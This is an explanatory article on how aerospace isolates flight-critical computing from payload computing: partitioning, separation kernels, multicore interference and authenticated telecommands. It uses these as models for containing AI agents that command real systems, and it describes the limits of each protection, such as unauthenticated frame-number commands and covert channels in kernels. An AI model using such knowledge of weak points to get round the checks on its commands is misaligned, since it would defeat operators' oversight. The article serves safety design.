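# Isolating the flight processor: what aerospace separation of flight-critical and payload computing offers AI agents that command real systems

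## Why is flight control kept apart from everything else?

Flight control keeps an aircraft or spacecraft pointed and moving as it should. On most modern vehicles, a computer called the flight processor does this by executing the commands on which safe flight depends. It shares the vehicle with other computers, such as those that run an airliner's seat-back screens and passenger Wi-Fi or a satellite's cameras and experiments. A payload computer serves the mission's purpose, but the vehicle can fly without it. Aerospace engineers separate the flight processor from the less important equipment so that a software crash, wiring fault or intruder there cannot bring down the vehicle.

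People now connect AI systems to equipment that those systems could damage. One possible way to limit the harm is to separate critical computing from everything else, as aerospace engineers already do with flight control. A small satellite shows most of how this separation works.

### A nine-kilogram satellite

Φsat-2 (pronounced "phisat-2") is an Earth-observation satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in August 2024 to test AI programs in orbit. ESA's *Facts and figures* gives its mass as 9 kilograms, its dimensions as 22 by 10 by 33 centimetres and its altitude as 510 kilometres. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) lists four reaction wheels, a camera for visible and near-infrared light and a dedicated payload computer, but no engine. The example used here is a hypothetical satellite like Φsat-2, with common practice filling any gaps in the published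 descriptions.

A satellite's radio carries telecommands (instructions from the ground) up and health reports down. Φsat-2 has one radio band for that traffic and another for its pictures. The radio passes telecommands to the flight processor, which interprets and executes them, according to *Command & Data Handling*, TU Delft's lecture notes on spacecraft design. The processor also monitors the available power and can switch off non-critical equipment before vital equipment runs short. On the example satellite, it controls attitude (the direction the craft points) too.

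The payload computer turns raw camera readings into usable images and runs an image model, a neural network trained on example pictures to recognise cloud. Radio time is scarce and a picture of cloud tops is usually useless, so Φsat-2 sorts its images in orbit and sends down only the clear ones, as ESA's *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation* explains.

The reaction wheels do the turning. Each is a small flywheel on a motor, fixed inside the body. A satellite has no ground or water to push against, but its total angular momentum (its quantity of rotation, wheels included) stays constant unless something outside twists it:

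body's inertia × body's turning rate + wheel's inertia × wheel's turning rate = constant

If the motor spins the wheel faster in one direction, the body turns in the other, and it stops when the motor brings the wheel back to its old speed. A uniform nine-kilogram block of this size needs only about 0.002 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum to turn at one degree per second about the axis parallel to its shortest side. The pointing equipment chapter of NASA's yearly survey of parts for such craft, *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026), lists a 137-gram wheel that can store ten times as much.

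Thin air and sunlight constantly twist the satellite slightly. The wheels counter this by changing speed, but a wheel that has reached top speed is saturated and can't counter any more. Slowing it back down requires a push from outside, which a satellite without an engine gets from magnetic torquers, coils that pull against the Earth's magnetic field. Three wheels at right angles are enough to point the satellite in any direction. Because wheels often fail, small satellites commonly carry a fourth, mounted at a slant, that can partly replace any of the others.

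### One orbit, and two ways to fail

At 510 kilometres, an orbit takes about 95 minutes. Albani and colleagues give about twelve imaging sessions a day, with up to 45 minutes of processing for each, so on most orbits the satellite has one session and may spend about half the orbit processing the images.

Suppose a satellite has just come out of the Earth's shadow with a partly drained battery. The flight processor reads the star tracker, a camera that finds the satellite's orientation from the positions of stars, and commands the wheels to turn the solar panels towards the Sun. A ground station comes into view and sends a command to photograph a stretch of coast some minutes later. The flight processor stores the command and, at the set time, points the camera at the target and holds it there. An error of one degree would move the centre of the picture by about nine kilometres.

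The payload computer then collects the readings, corrects them and runs the cloud model. Meanwhile the flight processor has already turned the panels back to the Sun and is unloading the wheels, which the payload computer never needs to command during the orbit. In the arrangement TU Delft describes for satellites with a lot of data, the images travel to storage over their own fast link, which leaves the flight processor free for work that cannot wait. At the next ground station, the flight processor only has to command the transmitter to send the stored data.

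If the payload computer freezes, the satellite loses a picture or a week of pictures, but its panels still face the Sun and its radio still works. Operators can have the flight processor cut power to the frozen computer and restart it, or they can send up new software. If neither works, the mission may be ruined for whoever paid for it, but operators still have control of a working satellite.

If the flight processor freezes, no computer corrects the attitude, so the craft drifts, the panels turn away from the Sun and the battery runs down. Telecommands still reach the receiver, but the processor that should execute them has stopped. Designers therefore add remedies that do not depend on its software. One is the watchdog timer, which the University of Hawai'i's *Typical Avionics* describes as a counter that a working computer must keep resetting. If the resets stop, the timer runs out and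 triggers a restart. Many satellites also have a backup command route that bypasses the flight processor. It uses simple electrical pulses and, according to TU Delft, can do little beyond switching units on or off and restoring default settings.

Neither remedy helps much against a flight processor that runs smoothly but issues the wrong commands. Corrupted attitude software can keep resetting the watchdog on schedule while it makes the craft spin faster. This is probably the best reason to keep other software away from the flight processor, since a subverted computer may look healthy until the craft's battery is flat, whereas a stopped one is easy to detect.

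### Safe mode

When something serious goes wrong and the flight processor still works, most spacecraft fall back on a safe mode, a minimal state in which they can wait safely for help. ESA's Integral space telescope switches off everything except its most basic functions and turns its solar panels to the Sun (ESA, 2023). ESA's Solar Orbiter also restarts its software, and people on the ground find the cause before they bring the instruments back, according to *Solar Orbiter prepared for worst case scenario*. Merlin, a satellite of the French space agency CNES, has a similar "survival mode". This is also the first mode it enters after launch, once it has switched itself on and unfolded its panels, according to CNES's *Satellite modes*.

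In safe mode, the example satellite keeps its payload computer off, points its solar panels at the Sun, and listens on its radio. The drawback is that no pictures arrive until the operators understand what happened.

Safe mode works only if the equipment and software it uses still work, so designers must protect them from everything else on board. The Integral satellite's safe mode relied on thrusters, which fired for the last time in 2020, and the control team had to devise a new safe mode that could do without them. Safe mode is also possible only because a satellite can switch off nearly everything and wait, which an airliner at cruising height can't do.

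### From separate boxes to shared hardware

Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) describes traditional aircraft, in which autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management each had their own computer system and exchanged little except sensor and control data. Engineers call this a federated architecture. A fault in one function tended to stay in that function's computer, and Rushby calls this containment a by-product of the layout.

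A large jet of the mid-2000s could have 50 individual systems and 100 processor boxes, according to Aviation Today's *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (2006), and each replaceable unit had its own casing, power supply and processor. The alternative, integrated modular avionics, uses fewer, more powerful computers, each running the software of many functions. Boeing said this saved 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms) on its 787 against comparable earlier aircraft, according to Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007). Accounts of the Airbus A380 differ a little. ESA's *Airbus A380* (2014) reports that the approach halved the number of processor units, whereas the 2007 article reports that Airbus cut the number of part numbers by half, which would mean half as many kinds of unit to buy and stock.

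Spacecraft builders have the same motive, since every kilogram must be launched and every watt must come from the solar panels. ESA's *IMA Separation Kernel Qualification* (2016) lists mass, volume and power as drawbacks of giving each function its own computer. It also lists a benefit, that teams can test separate programs in parallel and largely independently. The slides of *EagleEye Evolution towards Time and Space Partioning*, from a project for ESA that began in 2012, include putting the flight software and the payload software on one processor, which is the merger most relevant here. Small satellites are moving the same way. NASA notes that builders used to add a fast processor as a separate payload element and can now integrate such hardware into the main flight computer.

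On the example satellite, merging the two computers would save a circuit board and some power, but the image model's program could then disrupt flight control by accident. A bug could overwrite the memory in which the attitude software keeps its estimate of where the craft is pointing, or a 45-minute image job could occupy the processor when a wheel correction is due. Neither accident is possible when the functions run in two boxes joined by a cable. If they share one box, engineers have to design the protection and show that it works. They typically give each function a partition, which is a share of memory, processor time and devices that software outside it cannot affect.

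Designers consider more than weight, and some of the other factors, such as radiation, favour two separate computers. Graphics processors suit neural networks well but are highly susceptible to radiation, and the University of Hawai'i text warns that a particle strike can silently corrupt their results. A designer may accept that risk for cloud detection but not for attitude control.

### Reach and authority

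Even computers in separate boxes share a battery, a metal frame and usually a data cable. Designers therefore need to ask separately whether a component can affect the flight processor by any path, which is its reachability, and what it may cause to happen through the interfaces it is allowed to use, which is its authority.

Satellite owners sometimes rent out space for another organisation's instrument, an arrangement known as a hosted payload. One chapter of NASA's *Hosted Payload Interface Guide for Proposers* (2018) is titled "Hosted Payload Imperative – Do No Harm". *Requirements for Partner Payloads Hosted on GSFC Spacecraft* (2019), a standard from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, treats that harm as physical. It requires engineers to examine electrical, structural, thermal, contamination and geometric faults that could spread from the instrument to its host, and it recommends protections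 such as fuses and vibration dampers. These measures all concern whether a fault can reach the host. The standard's minimum list doesn't include an instrument that sends a well-formed but harmful message.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Hosted Payload* guidance gives the host spacecraft authority over the instrument it carries. The host can override or end any transaction with the instrument, stop its movements, and reduce or cut its power. The instrument may start operating only on a valid command from the host, and it must never prevent the host from entering safe mode.

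The designers of the example satellite could let the payload computer request a second look on a later pass when the image model finds cloud over the target. The cable is already there, so reachability would not change. The payload computer's authority would depend on which messages the flight processor acts on. The flight processor could accept map coordinates and work out the manoeuvre itself, or it could accept wheel speeds directly, which would give the payload computer control of the satellite's attitude.

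Even a request that contains only coordinates can endanger the satellite. Suppose the model develops a fault and detects cloud in every scene. It then requests another look each time, the flight processor carries out each request, and the panels spend so long away from the Sun that the battery runs low. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because every message is valid and no memory is overwritten. A rule inside the flight processor would help, such as one repeat per orbit and none below a set battery level. But the rule is useless if the payload software can write to the flight processor's memory and change it.

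The ground link raises the same two questions of who can get a signal to the receiver and which telecommands the flight processor will then execute.

### Learned controllers and AI agents

The image model learned its behaviour from examples, but all it produces is a label on a picture. A learned controller is a system of the same family whose output moves something. Conventional attitude control can be as simple as a rule that an engineer writes down:

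turning force = −k × pointing error − c × turning rate

With k and c positive, the first term pushes the craft back toward its target and the second damps the swing, and a page-long proof shows that a rigid body with ideal wheels will settle. A learned controller replaces the rule with a neural network. A training program adjusts the network's many internal numbers over repeated trials, usually in simulation, until it points the craft well. The network may well outperform the written rule, for instance after a wheel has failed, but it is much harder to prove what it will do in a situation that training never covered.

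An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools or commands. Today it is usually built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program, changing a file or sending a message. An operations team could give an agent the satellite's control console and the task of keeping the battery healthy. The agent would read the health reports, consult the manual, and write and send telecommands. It could do this from outside the satellite without breaking through any partition, because the flight processor executes valid telecommands. The console is a privileged control channel, a path through which a sender can change the state of a real system. An agent with administrator credentials for a company's servers also has such a channel.

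Spaceflight has examples of both cases. NASA's survey mentions work on learned attitude control for small satellites and a language-model agent for thermal management that went aboard the International Space Station in 2025.

Aerospace practice already has a place for a learned component that does a payload computer's job. The difficulty begins when the component is in the wheel control loop or at the console, on the side of the boundary that the separation is meant to protect. Can engineers divide computers, permissions and command channels so that a learned controller or AI agent that fails, or is taken over by an attacker, does no more harm than the loss of a payload computer? The image model can do its job without any authority over the wheels, but an agent whose job is to send commands needs some authority, so its designers have to decide how much it needs and what will check each command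 before the system carries it out.

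## How is one function kept from affecting another?

If the builders of the example satellite merge its two computers, so that the image model runs on the flight processor, they have to design protection that keeps the two functions from affecting each other. Rushby's "Gold Standard" for this protection is that a partitioned computer should provide "fault containment equivalent to an idealized system" in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions.

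### Why separate boxes are the yardstick

Regulators expect developers to check software in proportion to the harm it could do. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software from Level A, where a malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, down to Level E. In a federated architecture, developers can grade each function's software separately. On a shared computer, a Level E program that can overwrite a Level A program's memory is as dangerous as the Level A program. Developers must either check everything on the computer to Level A or make sure the less critical program can't affect the Level A one.

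For the second option, DO-178C's central rule, as quoted by Blasum in *Partitioning in Safety and Security*, is that a partitioned component "should not be allowed to contaminate another component's code", data storage, or input and output. *Industrial Appl. of a Partitioning Scheduler to Support Mixed Criticality Systems* (2019), a paper from Rolls-Royce, states that software at a high level needs isolation in both space and time from "unproven" software at a lower one. By Rushby's definitions, space partitioning keeps the software in one partition from changing another's programs or private data, or commanding its devices. Time partitioning keeps it from affecting the service that another partition gets from shared resources, including how soon and how regularly that service comes.

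Nobody can test an idealised system, so engineers at the avionics company Collins suggested a more practical requirement: the behaviour and performance of software in one partition must not depend on the software in the others. A team can run the attitude software with the other partitions empty, then with them full, and look for any difference.

Neither version covers a failure of the processor itself, since a function with its own processor could suffer that too.

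### Memory and devices

Most processors have at least two modes. In supervisor mode, a program can use every instruction. In user mode, the hardware blocks dangerous instructions, such as the one that halts the processor, and a circuit called the memory management unit checks every memory access against a set of tables. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in supervisor mode, so only the kernel can change the tables.

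On the example satellite, the tables assign the payload and flight partitions separate ranges of addresses. If a bug in the image program makes it try to write to the address where the attitude software keeps its pointing estimate, the hardware blocks the write and hands control to the kernel. A report on real-time operating systems from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises developers to finalize the tables before any application starts. It also advises checking them with a tool independent of the software that generated them, since a wrong entry could undo the protection.

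Correct tables can still be corrupted in orbit. Rushby points out that a particle strike on the memory management unit could flip one bit of an entry and repeatedly send one partition's writes into another's memory. A simpler unit that only compared addresses with hard-wired limits would be safer, but commercial processors usually come with a complicated one built in.

The same tables protect most devices, because a processor usually controls a device by reading and writing special addresses. If the payload partition's table leaves out the addresses of the reaction wheels, the image program can't turn them. Two partitions can safely read the same temperature sensor, but a device that accepts commands is riskier to share, because one partition could leave it in a state the other can't use. Rushby would give such a device to a third partition that screens the commands.

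Some devices can bypass the tables. A camera produces too much data for the processor to copy piece by piece, so the camera writes directly to memory, a technique called direct memory access. On some hardware these writes never pass through the memory management unit, so if faulty payload software gives the camera the wrong destination, the picture can overwrite the flight software. Some chips have a second unit that checks devices' writes. Rushby also suggests the cruder remedy of cutting or hard-wiring some of the device's address lines. If the memory has 2³⁰ addresses and engineers wire the highest of the camera's 30 lines permanently to 1, the camera can reach only the upper half of memory, whatever address the software gives it.

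### A 100-millisecond schedule

The simplest way to share a processor's time is a fixed cycle. If attitude control has to run ten times a second, the designers could divide every 100 milliseconds (ms) like this:

| Time in the cycle | Partition | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Flight | Read the star tracker, command the wheels |
| 20–35 ms | Radio | Unpack telecommands, send health reports |
| 35–95 ms | Payload | Process images |
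| 95–100 ms | None | Margin for switching |

The image program gets 60 per cent of the processor, so a job that would take 45 minutes on its own computer takes 75. That still fits into a 95-minute orbit.

Suppose the image program gets stuck in an endless loop 50 ms into a cycle. Before starting the payload partition, the kernel set a hardware timer for the 95 ms mark. When the timer runs out, it interrupts the processor, which enters supervisor mode and runs the kernel. The kernel saves the payload partition's registers (the processor's small working store), loads those of the flight partition and starts it at 100 ms, so the wheels get their commands on time. In each later cycle, the payload partition resumes the loop and wastes another 60 ms, until the kernel or an operator restarts it. The image program can't switch the timer off, because that takes supervisor mode.

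The margin is needed because the kernel may be handling a request from the payload partition when the timer runs out, and it can't abandon some operations halfway. According to Blasum, who works for the partitioning-kernel maker SYSGO, the longest a partition can wait is the wait imposed by the schedule plus the time taken by the longest kernel operation. On this schedule, the developers must show that the longest operation and the switch together always take less than 5 ms.

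An overrun can also do harm after the payload partition has lost the processor. If the partition locked the satellite's data storage just before its time ran out, flight control would have to wait for a stuck program to release the lock. The kernel could break the lock, but the stored data might be half written. Rushby argues that partitions should never share such a resource directly, and that a separate partition should own the storage and serve both.

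Interrupts from devices are a similar problem. A faulty camera might interrupt the processor 50,000 times a second. If each interrupt took 10 microseconds to handle, the 1,000 that arrived during flight control's 20 ms would use half of that time. The kernel can block the camera's interrupts until the payload partition's turn, or the payload software can check the camera at set times instead. The FAA's report notes that ARINC 653, the industry standard for partitioned avionics, recommends the second method.

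A fixed cycle is slow to react. A telecommand that arrives just after the radio partition's turn ends, at 35 ms in the cycle, waits 85 ms for the next turn. Flight control receives it 165 ms after it arrived. A satellite can easily tolerate that delay. The computer can instead choose each task by priority as it runs, which is quicker but makes it harder to show that every task will always meet its deadline. Rushby attributes communications breakdowns on NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission in 1997 to a known flaw of such schedulers, in which a low-priority task can hold up an urgent one.

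### Messages through fixed ports

The flight partition must signal the payload partition when it is time to take a picture, so the two cannot be completely isolated. Designers therefore list every permitted channel in advance, with its sender and receiver. A program can write only to its own ports, and the configuration determines where each port leads.

Rushby adds several rules. Every pair of partitions needs its own buffer (the piece of memory where messages wait), or a third partition could overwrite a message before the receiver reads it. The receiver's developers must assume that the sender, whenever it is running, can write anything into the buffer. On a fixed schedule, no partition may stop and wait for a reply, because a faulty partition could then hold up a healthy one by never answering. The receiver should honour only a set number of requests, so that a faulty sender can't overload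 it.

A message may also be out of date by the time the receiver's turn comes. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender attaches an expiry time. Suppose an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1 per cent of its range per second, and the sender guarantees its reading to within 0.5 per cent. The reading is then valid for 500 ms. The receiver can check this with only a clock, without modelling how the oil temperature changes.

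### What a proof of separation would prove

The Collins test, with the other partitions first empty and then full, has an exact mathematical counterpart called noninterference, which comes from research on computer security. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, explains the basic form. Let w be any sequence of instructions from all the partitions, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with the payload partition's instructions taken out. The payload partition does not interfere with flight control if, for every possible w:

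what flight control observes after w = what flight control observes after purge(w)

The definition's great strength is that it doesn't mention any particular path. The equation fails if any path exists, including one that nobody would have thought to put on a list of blocked paths.

Blasum gives an example from a small kernel called Fiasco.OC, which let programs map a page of memory (make it available for their own use) at most 2,047 times in total. If one partition used up all the mappings of a page that everyone could read, another partition's request for the same page failed. Without the first partition's actions, the request would have succeeded, so the two sides of the equation differ, even though neither partition wrote to the other's memory. Blasum is concerned that two conspiring programs could use this to pass secrets one bit at a time. But a program with an ordinary bug could also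 use up the mappings and cause a healthy partition to fail.

Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one at a time. As Rushby explains, a theorem reduces the job to three conditions on single steps. Say that two states of the computer look alike to flight control if they agree on its own memory and on that of every partition allowed to influence it. The conditions are:

- States that look alike to flight control give it the same outputs.
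- The same instruction, applied to two states that look alike, leaves two states that look alike.
- An instruction from the payload partition leaves the state looking as it did before.

Comparing a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged one shows why these conditions are enough. The two runs start alike. Each payload instruction changes nothing visible to flight control, and every other instruction keeps the runs alike, so the outputs match at the end.

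Strict noninterference, however, would prevent the payload partition from requesting a second look at a cloudy target. Di Vito considers it too strong for avionics for this reason, and instead requires that a shared computer produce no behaviour that separate computers couldn't also produce. This requirement is close to a mathematical statement of Rushby's yardstick. Other versions of noninterference let one partition influence another only through a named go-between. Such a proof can establish that the request travels only through its port, but not whether turning the satellite is a good idea. Di Vito's model also leaves out time, so a computer could satisfy it and still deliver every wheel command a second late.

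### Separation kernels and ARINC 653

If the partitions run on top of a full operating system, a bug in its file system or network code may break the isolation between them. A separation kernel avoids this by enforcing only the partitions and the permitted messages between them. Each partition includes its own copy of any other operating-system services it needs.

*The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong et al., 2008) traces the idea to an earlier proposal by co-author Rushby, who drew on a British encryption system. Such a system takes in readable messages, encrypts their contents and sends them out on an open network. The addresses have to bypass the encryption so that the network can deliver the messages. A separation kernel can guarantee that data leaves only through the encryption unit or the bypass, but it can't detect whether the bypass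 carries addresses or stolen text. A small, carefully checked program in the bypass has to do that.

The kernel therefore only allocates the hardware, and separate programs that are small enough to examine enforce the rules about content. On the example satellite, one such program would sit between the payload partition's port and flight control and enforce the limit of one repeat picture per orbit.

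ARINC 653 standardises the interface between a partitioning kernel and the applications above it. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) count 57 services, including starting and stopping partitions, sending messages and reporting faults. The standard describes these services in more than 100 pages of informal text. Partitions take turns in a fixed cycle, and within each partition the most urgent process runs first.

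A kernel can provide all 57 services and still separate its partitions badly. According to Blasum, most of the standard concerns an interface that lets developers move programs between kernels. The standard's memory rule requires, at a minimum, that a partition can't write outside its own area, so a compliant kernel might let the payload partition read flight control's data.

Zhao and colleagues looked for less obvious gaps. They built a mathematical model of the standard's main functions, with computer-checked proofs, and compared it with the code of three kernels: VxWorks 653, XtratuM and POK. They found six covert channels, which are unintended paths for information, in the standard and the kernels. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication*, had already traced flaws from the standard into two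 open-source kernels. The kernels were working products, and *Securely Partitioning Spacecraft Computing Resources* (2011) reports that engineers had assessed XtratuM for spacecraft several years before. An information leak doesn't itself command hardware such as a reaction wheel, so the findings matter more for secrecy than for flight safety, but they show that following the standard exactly is not enough to satisfy the noninterference equation.

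### One chip or two

Two processors with their own power supplies, clocks and memories come much closer to the idealised system than two partitions on one chip. Developers who partition a chip need evidence that the kernel, the tables, the schedule and the memory management unit are all correct. With two processors, most of these questions don't arise, and the link between the processors is the main thing left to examine.

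Two processors also fail separately. A short circuit or a stopped clock on the payload board leaves the flight processor running, whereas on a shared chip it stops everything. Operators of a shared chip also can't respond to a fault by cutting power to the payload partition alone. A second computer can help when a kernel goes wrong. A design flaw in the kernel of NASA's Magellan spacecraft once left a program in a loop that did nothing but reset the watchdog timer. Rushby reports that Magellan recovered because other components reset the computer.

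Separate processors usually still share a data bus, a cable that carries messages for all of them. A processor that transmits without stopping, which engineers call a babbling idiot, can block messages from all the others. Separate processors therefore still need a form of time partitioning, which a bus guardian provides. This independent circuit lets its processor transmit only in that processor's own time slots.

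Separation can also make a vehicle harder to control if it splits a single control task, even when it contains faults well. On older airliners, the automatic throttle managed the engines and the autopilot managed the pitch of the nose, although a change in either affects the other. Rushby quotes an engineer's complaint that the two systems constantly upset each other, especially in turbulence. In Rushby's view, this artificial split helped produce the confusing autopilot modes that investigators have linked to fatal crashes. Cloud detection and attitude control aren't coupled in this way, so a second processor is probably worth the added weight on the example satellite.

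### When several cores share memory

The 100 ms schedule was for a chip that runs one program at a time. Most modern chips have several cores, which can each run a different program but share the main memory and the connections to it. They often also share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The image program can therefore slow flight control down even when both stay within their own partitions.

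Suppose flight control has a 20 ms deadline and needs 6 ms of calculation plus 100,000 trips to main memory. At 60 nanoseconds each, the trips add another 6 ms, so flight control finishes in 12 ms. Now suppose three other cores start processing images, and each of flight control's trips has to wait for one trip by each of them. Each trip then takes 240 nanoseconds, so the trips take 24 ms and flight control takes 30 ms in total. It misses its deadline even though no partition has touched another's memory or exceeded its own allotted time. A shared cache can make this worse, because image data may push out data that flight control was about to reuse, forcing more trips to main memory.

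The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls any such path an interference channel. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) sets out one accepted way to deal with these channels, though applicants may propose another. For software of Levels A and B, the applicant must identify the interference channels, reduce their effects and verify that the reduction works. The applicant must also show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply. If the chip and its kernel provide robust partitioning, developers may test each program and measure its longest running time separately. Otherwise, when they test a program that interference can still affect, they must run all the software together on the actual chip in its final configuration. EASA puts less trust in simulations, because the interference happens inside mechanisms that the chip's maker does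 not disclose.

EASA's definition of robust time partitioning is looser than the Collins version of Rushby's standard. It allows a program to run more slowly when the other cores are busy, as long as the program stays within its allotted time. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* gives two terms from certification authorities that fit this difference. A component is strictly protected from another if the other cannot affect its operation, and safely protected if the other cannot affect its safety. EASA's definition is closer to safe protection. The simplest way to meet it is to reserve more time, so flight control might get 35 ms even though 20 ms is enough when the other cores are idle. Reserving the extra time loses some of the speed that builders wanted from using several cores.

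A tighter bound on the delay would waste less, but researchers are still working out how to calculate one. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) adds interference from other cores to the worst-case running times of small test programs, and *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) bounds the interference one memory access at a time. Regulatory guidance is also incomplete. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), the American counterpart of EASA's document, leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because industry and the authorities don't yet know enough about it.

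EASA also advises applicants to consider a safety net, a mechanism outside the chip that detects and contains the chip's failures. Both regulators exempt cores that are connected only by conventional avionics data buses and share no memory or cache. The example satellite's two original computers are connected this way, by a cable.

### What still has to cross

No mission can completely remove the link between a payload and the spacecraft that carries it. *Compromise Hosted Payload* (2022), an entry in SPARTA, The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, lists what passes between a hosted payload and its host: power, time, housekeeping data (temperatures, voltages and other signs of health) and the payload's own data on its way to the ground.

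Power and time are the easiest to make safe because both can flow one way, from the host to the payload, with no reply. The host supplies the current and broadcasts the time, which the payload needs to label its pictures.

The flight processor has to read housekeeping data from the payload computer, which may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. The flight software should therefore accept only fixed-length messages and reject impossible readings. The flight processor can avoid some of the risk by measuring the payload's temperature and current with its own sensors.

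Maintenance is the most dangerous crossing. SPARTA's entry mentions mode changes, new data tables and firmware updates, and links that are active only during maintenance or emergencies. A link that can replace software can defeat any partition, because whoever controls it can rewrite the program on the other side. Operators still need the link, since it may be their only way to repair a payload computer that no longer starts. Designers can let the flight processor load software into the payload computer but never the reverse, and they can keep the link closed until an operator on the ground orders it to be opened. The boundary then depends on whether the satellite can distinguish the operator's telecommand from a forged one.

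## How does a remote command reach the flight processor?

Suppose the example satellite's health reports show one reaction wheel drawing more current than it used to. The operators want to speed the wheel up by 600 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds and see how it responds. Attitude control would counteract the change, so the flight software has to suspend it during the test, which makes the test slightly dangerous. The telecommand goes through checks at the control centre, in the satellite's receiver and in the flight software before the wheel's motor responds.

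### From the console to the antenna

The operator picks the command from a database that lists every command the satellite accepts and the permitted range of each value. The control software compares the request with those limits and with the latest health report. It can also restrict which commands each person may send, so that someone who runs the camera can't select commands for the wheels. A careful operator would have a colleague read a command like this one before it goes out.

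The control software then packs the command into a frame, the unit in which the satellite receives data. Many missions use a format from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common standards. If the command takes 20 bytes, the whole frame takes 50:

| Part of the frame | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frame header | 5 | Names the satellite and channel, and numbers the frame |
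| Segment header | 1 | Gives the destination on board |
| Security header | 6 | Identifies the key and carries a counter |
| Command | 20 | Wheel 3, 600 revolutions per minute faster |
| Authentication code | 16 | Shows that the sender holds the key |
| Error check | 2 | Reveals damage on the way |

The security header and authentication code are part of a CCSDS standard called Space Data Link Security (SDLS). CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains the reasoning behind it. The control centre computes the code from the command, the counter and a 256-bit secret key that only the control centre and the satellite hold. The ground station, often a remote site with few or no staff, forwards the finished frame. An intruder there could delay or destroy the frame, but an altered command would fail the satellite's check.

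The standard's basic setting for telecommands is authentication without encryption, so an eavesdropper can learn that the operators are testing a wheel, which rarely matters on a civilian mission. Encryption without authentication would be worse, because an attacker can alter encrypted bits without being able to read them, and the satellite would decrypt the result and might execute it.

### At the receiver

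The receiver first recalculates the two-byte error check and drops any frame that radio noise has damaged. This doesn't stop an attacker, since anyone can compute a correct error check for a forged frame.

The receiver then checks the frame's number to detect gaps. If it expects frame 41 and gets frame 42, it rejects 42 and waits for the ground to resend 41. A control command can change the expected number. CCSDS's *TC Space Data Link Protocol* (2020) defines this command as three bytes, the last of which is the new number. Control commands carry no authentication, so an attacker with a transmitter could set the expected number to 200 and make the receiver reject the operators' next frames. The operators can set it back with the same command. CCSDS accepts this risk because protecting the control commands would have made the standard incompatible with existing equipment.

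Next, the receiver computes its own authentication code from the command, the counter and its copy of the key. If the result differs from the code in the frame, it drops the frame. An attacker without the key can only guess. A cash machine stops accepting guesses after a few failures, but on a satellite an attacker could use such a limit to lock the operators out. CCSDS therefore sets no limit and relies on the length of the code. Its worst case is an attacker who sends 64 frames a second for 48 hours, the longest it assumes a key stays in use. That makes 11,059,200 attempts against 2¹²⁸ possible codes:

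chance of success ≈ 11,059,200 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

CCSDS wanted a lucky guess to be no more likely than radio noise producing a false command that passes the error checks. On the least noisy radio link it considered, this required 118 bits, which it rounded up to 128. It later doubled the key length from 128 to 256 bits because a quantum computer could search for a key in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer.

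Without the counter, an attacker could suspend attitude control again and again by replaying a recording of the wheel test command, which would still carry a correct code. The counter goes up by one with each frame, and nobody can change it without the key because the authentication code covers it. If the last accepted frame had the counter value 5,000 and the operators have set a window of 100, the receiver accepts only values from 5,001 to 5,100. The window allows for lost frames. A 32-bit counter lasts for about four billion frames.

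These protections can also lock out the rightful operators. Radiation may corrupt the stored keys, or the counters on the ground and on board may stop matching while a tumbling satellite can't report its count. CCSDS describes a separate set of recovery keys, reserved only for such emergencies and stored in memory that neither a power failure nor an operator's mistake can erase.

### In the flight software

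The destination in the segment header directs the wheel command to the flight processor, whose software looks it up in a fixed table and rejects it if it isn't there. Each table entry sets how many values the command takes, how long they may be and what range they must fall in. If the wheel is turning at 2,000 revolutions per minute and its limit is 6,000, an increase of 600 passes the range check.

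With a closed list of commands, engineers can work out before launch the worst that each one could do. They lose this advantage if one entry is "write these bytes to this memory address", which is as dangerous as a maintenance link that can replace software.

A command that passes every range check can still arrive at the wrong time. The European standards body ECSS (2025) requires that no telecommand cause the loss of the mission because it ran at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration. For critical functions, it suggests two independent telecommands, such as ARM and FIRE, that must both execute. On the example satellite, one telecommand could permit a wheel test within the next minute, and another could start it. If the start command arrives without permission, or the permission expires unused, the test doesn't run and attitude control continues.

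The Aerospace Corporation lists further rules for hazardous commands. The software should check that the necessary conditions hold and reject out-of-order commands that could do harm. Critical commands should differ from harmless ones by more than one bit. If 0110 meant "heater on" and 0111 meant "fire thruster", a single flipped bit could fire the thruster. Switching off a protection against a serious fault should take two separate messages. These rules work well against mistakes and corrupted data, but requiring two messages usually won't stop an attacker who can send authenticated commands.

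Once the command has passed, the flight software suspends attitude control and sends the new speed to the wheel's electronics. The operators then need to know whether the wheel turned, and a report that the software accepted the command wouldn't show that. ECSS requires health reports that show the satellite's condition without reference to earlier commands, and at least two independent measurements for critical functions.

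The wheel's speed sensor provides one measurement, and the star tracker can provide the other. If the wheel stores 0.02 newton-metre-seconds at 6,000 revolutions per minute, another 600 revolutions per minute add 0.002, and the body should turn the other way at about one degree per second. If the sensor reports the higher speed but the stars don't move in the star tracker's view, the sensor is probably faulty. After half a minute, the software slows the wheel and resumes attitude control.

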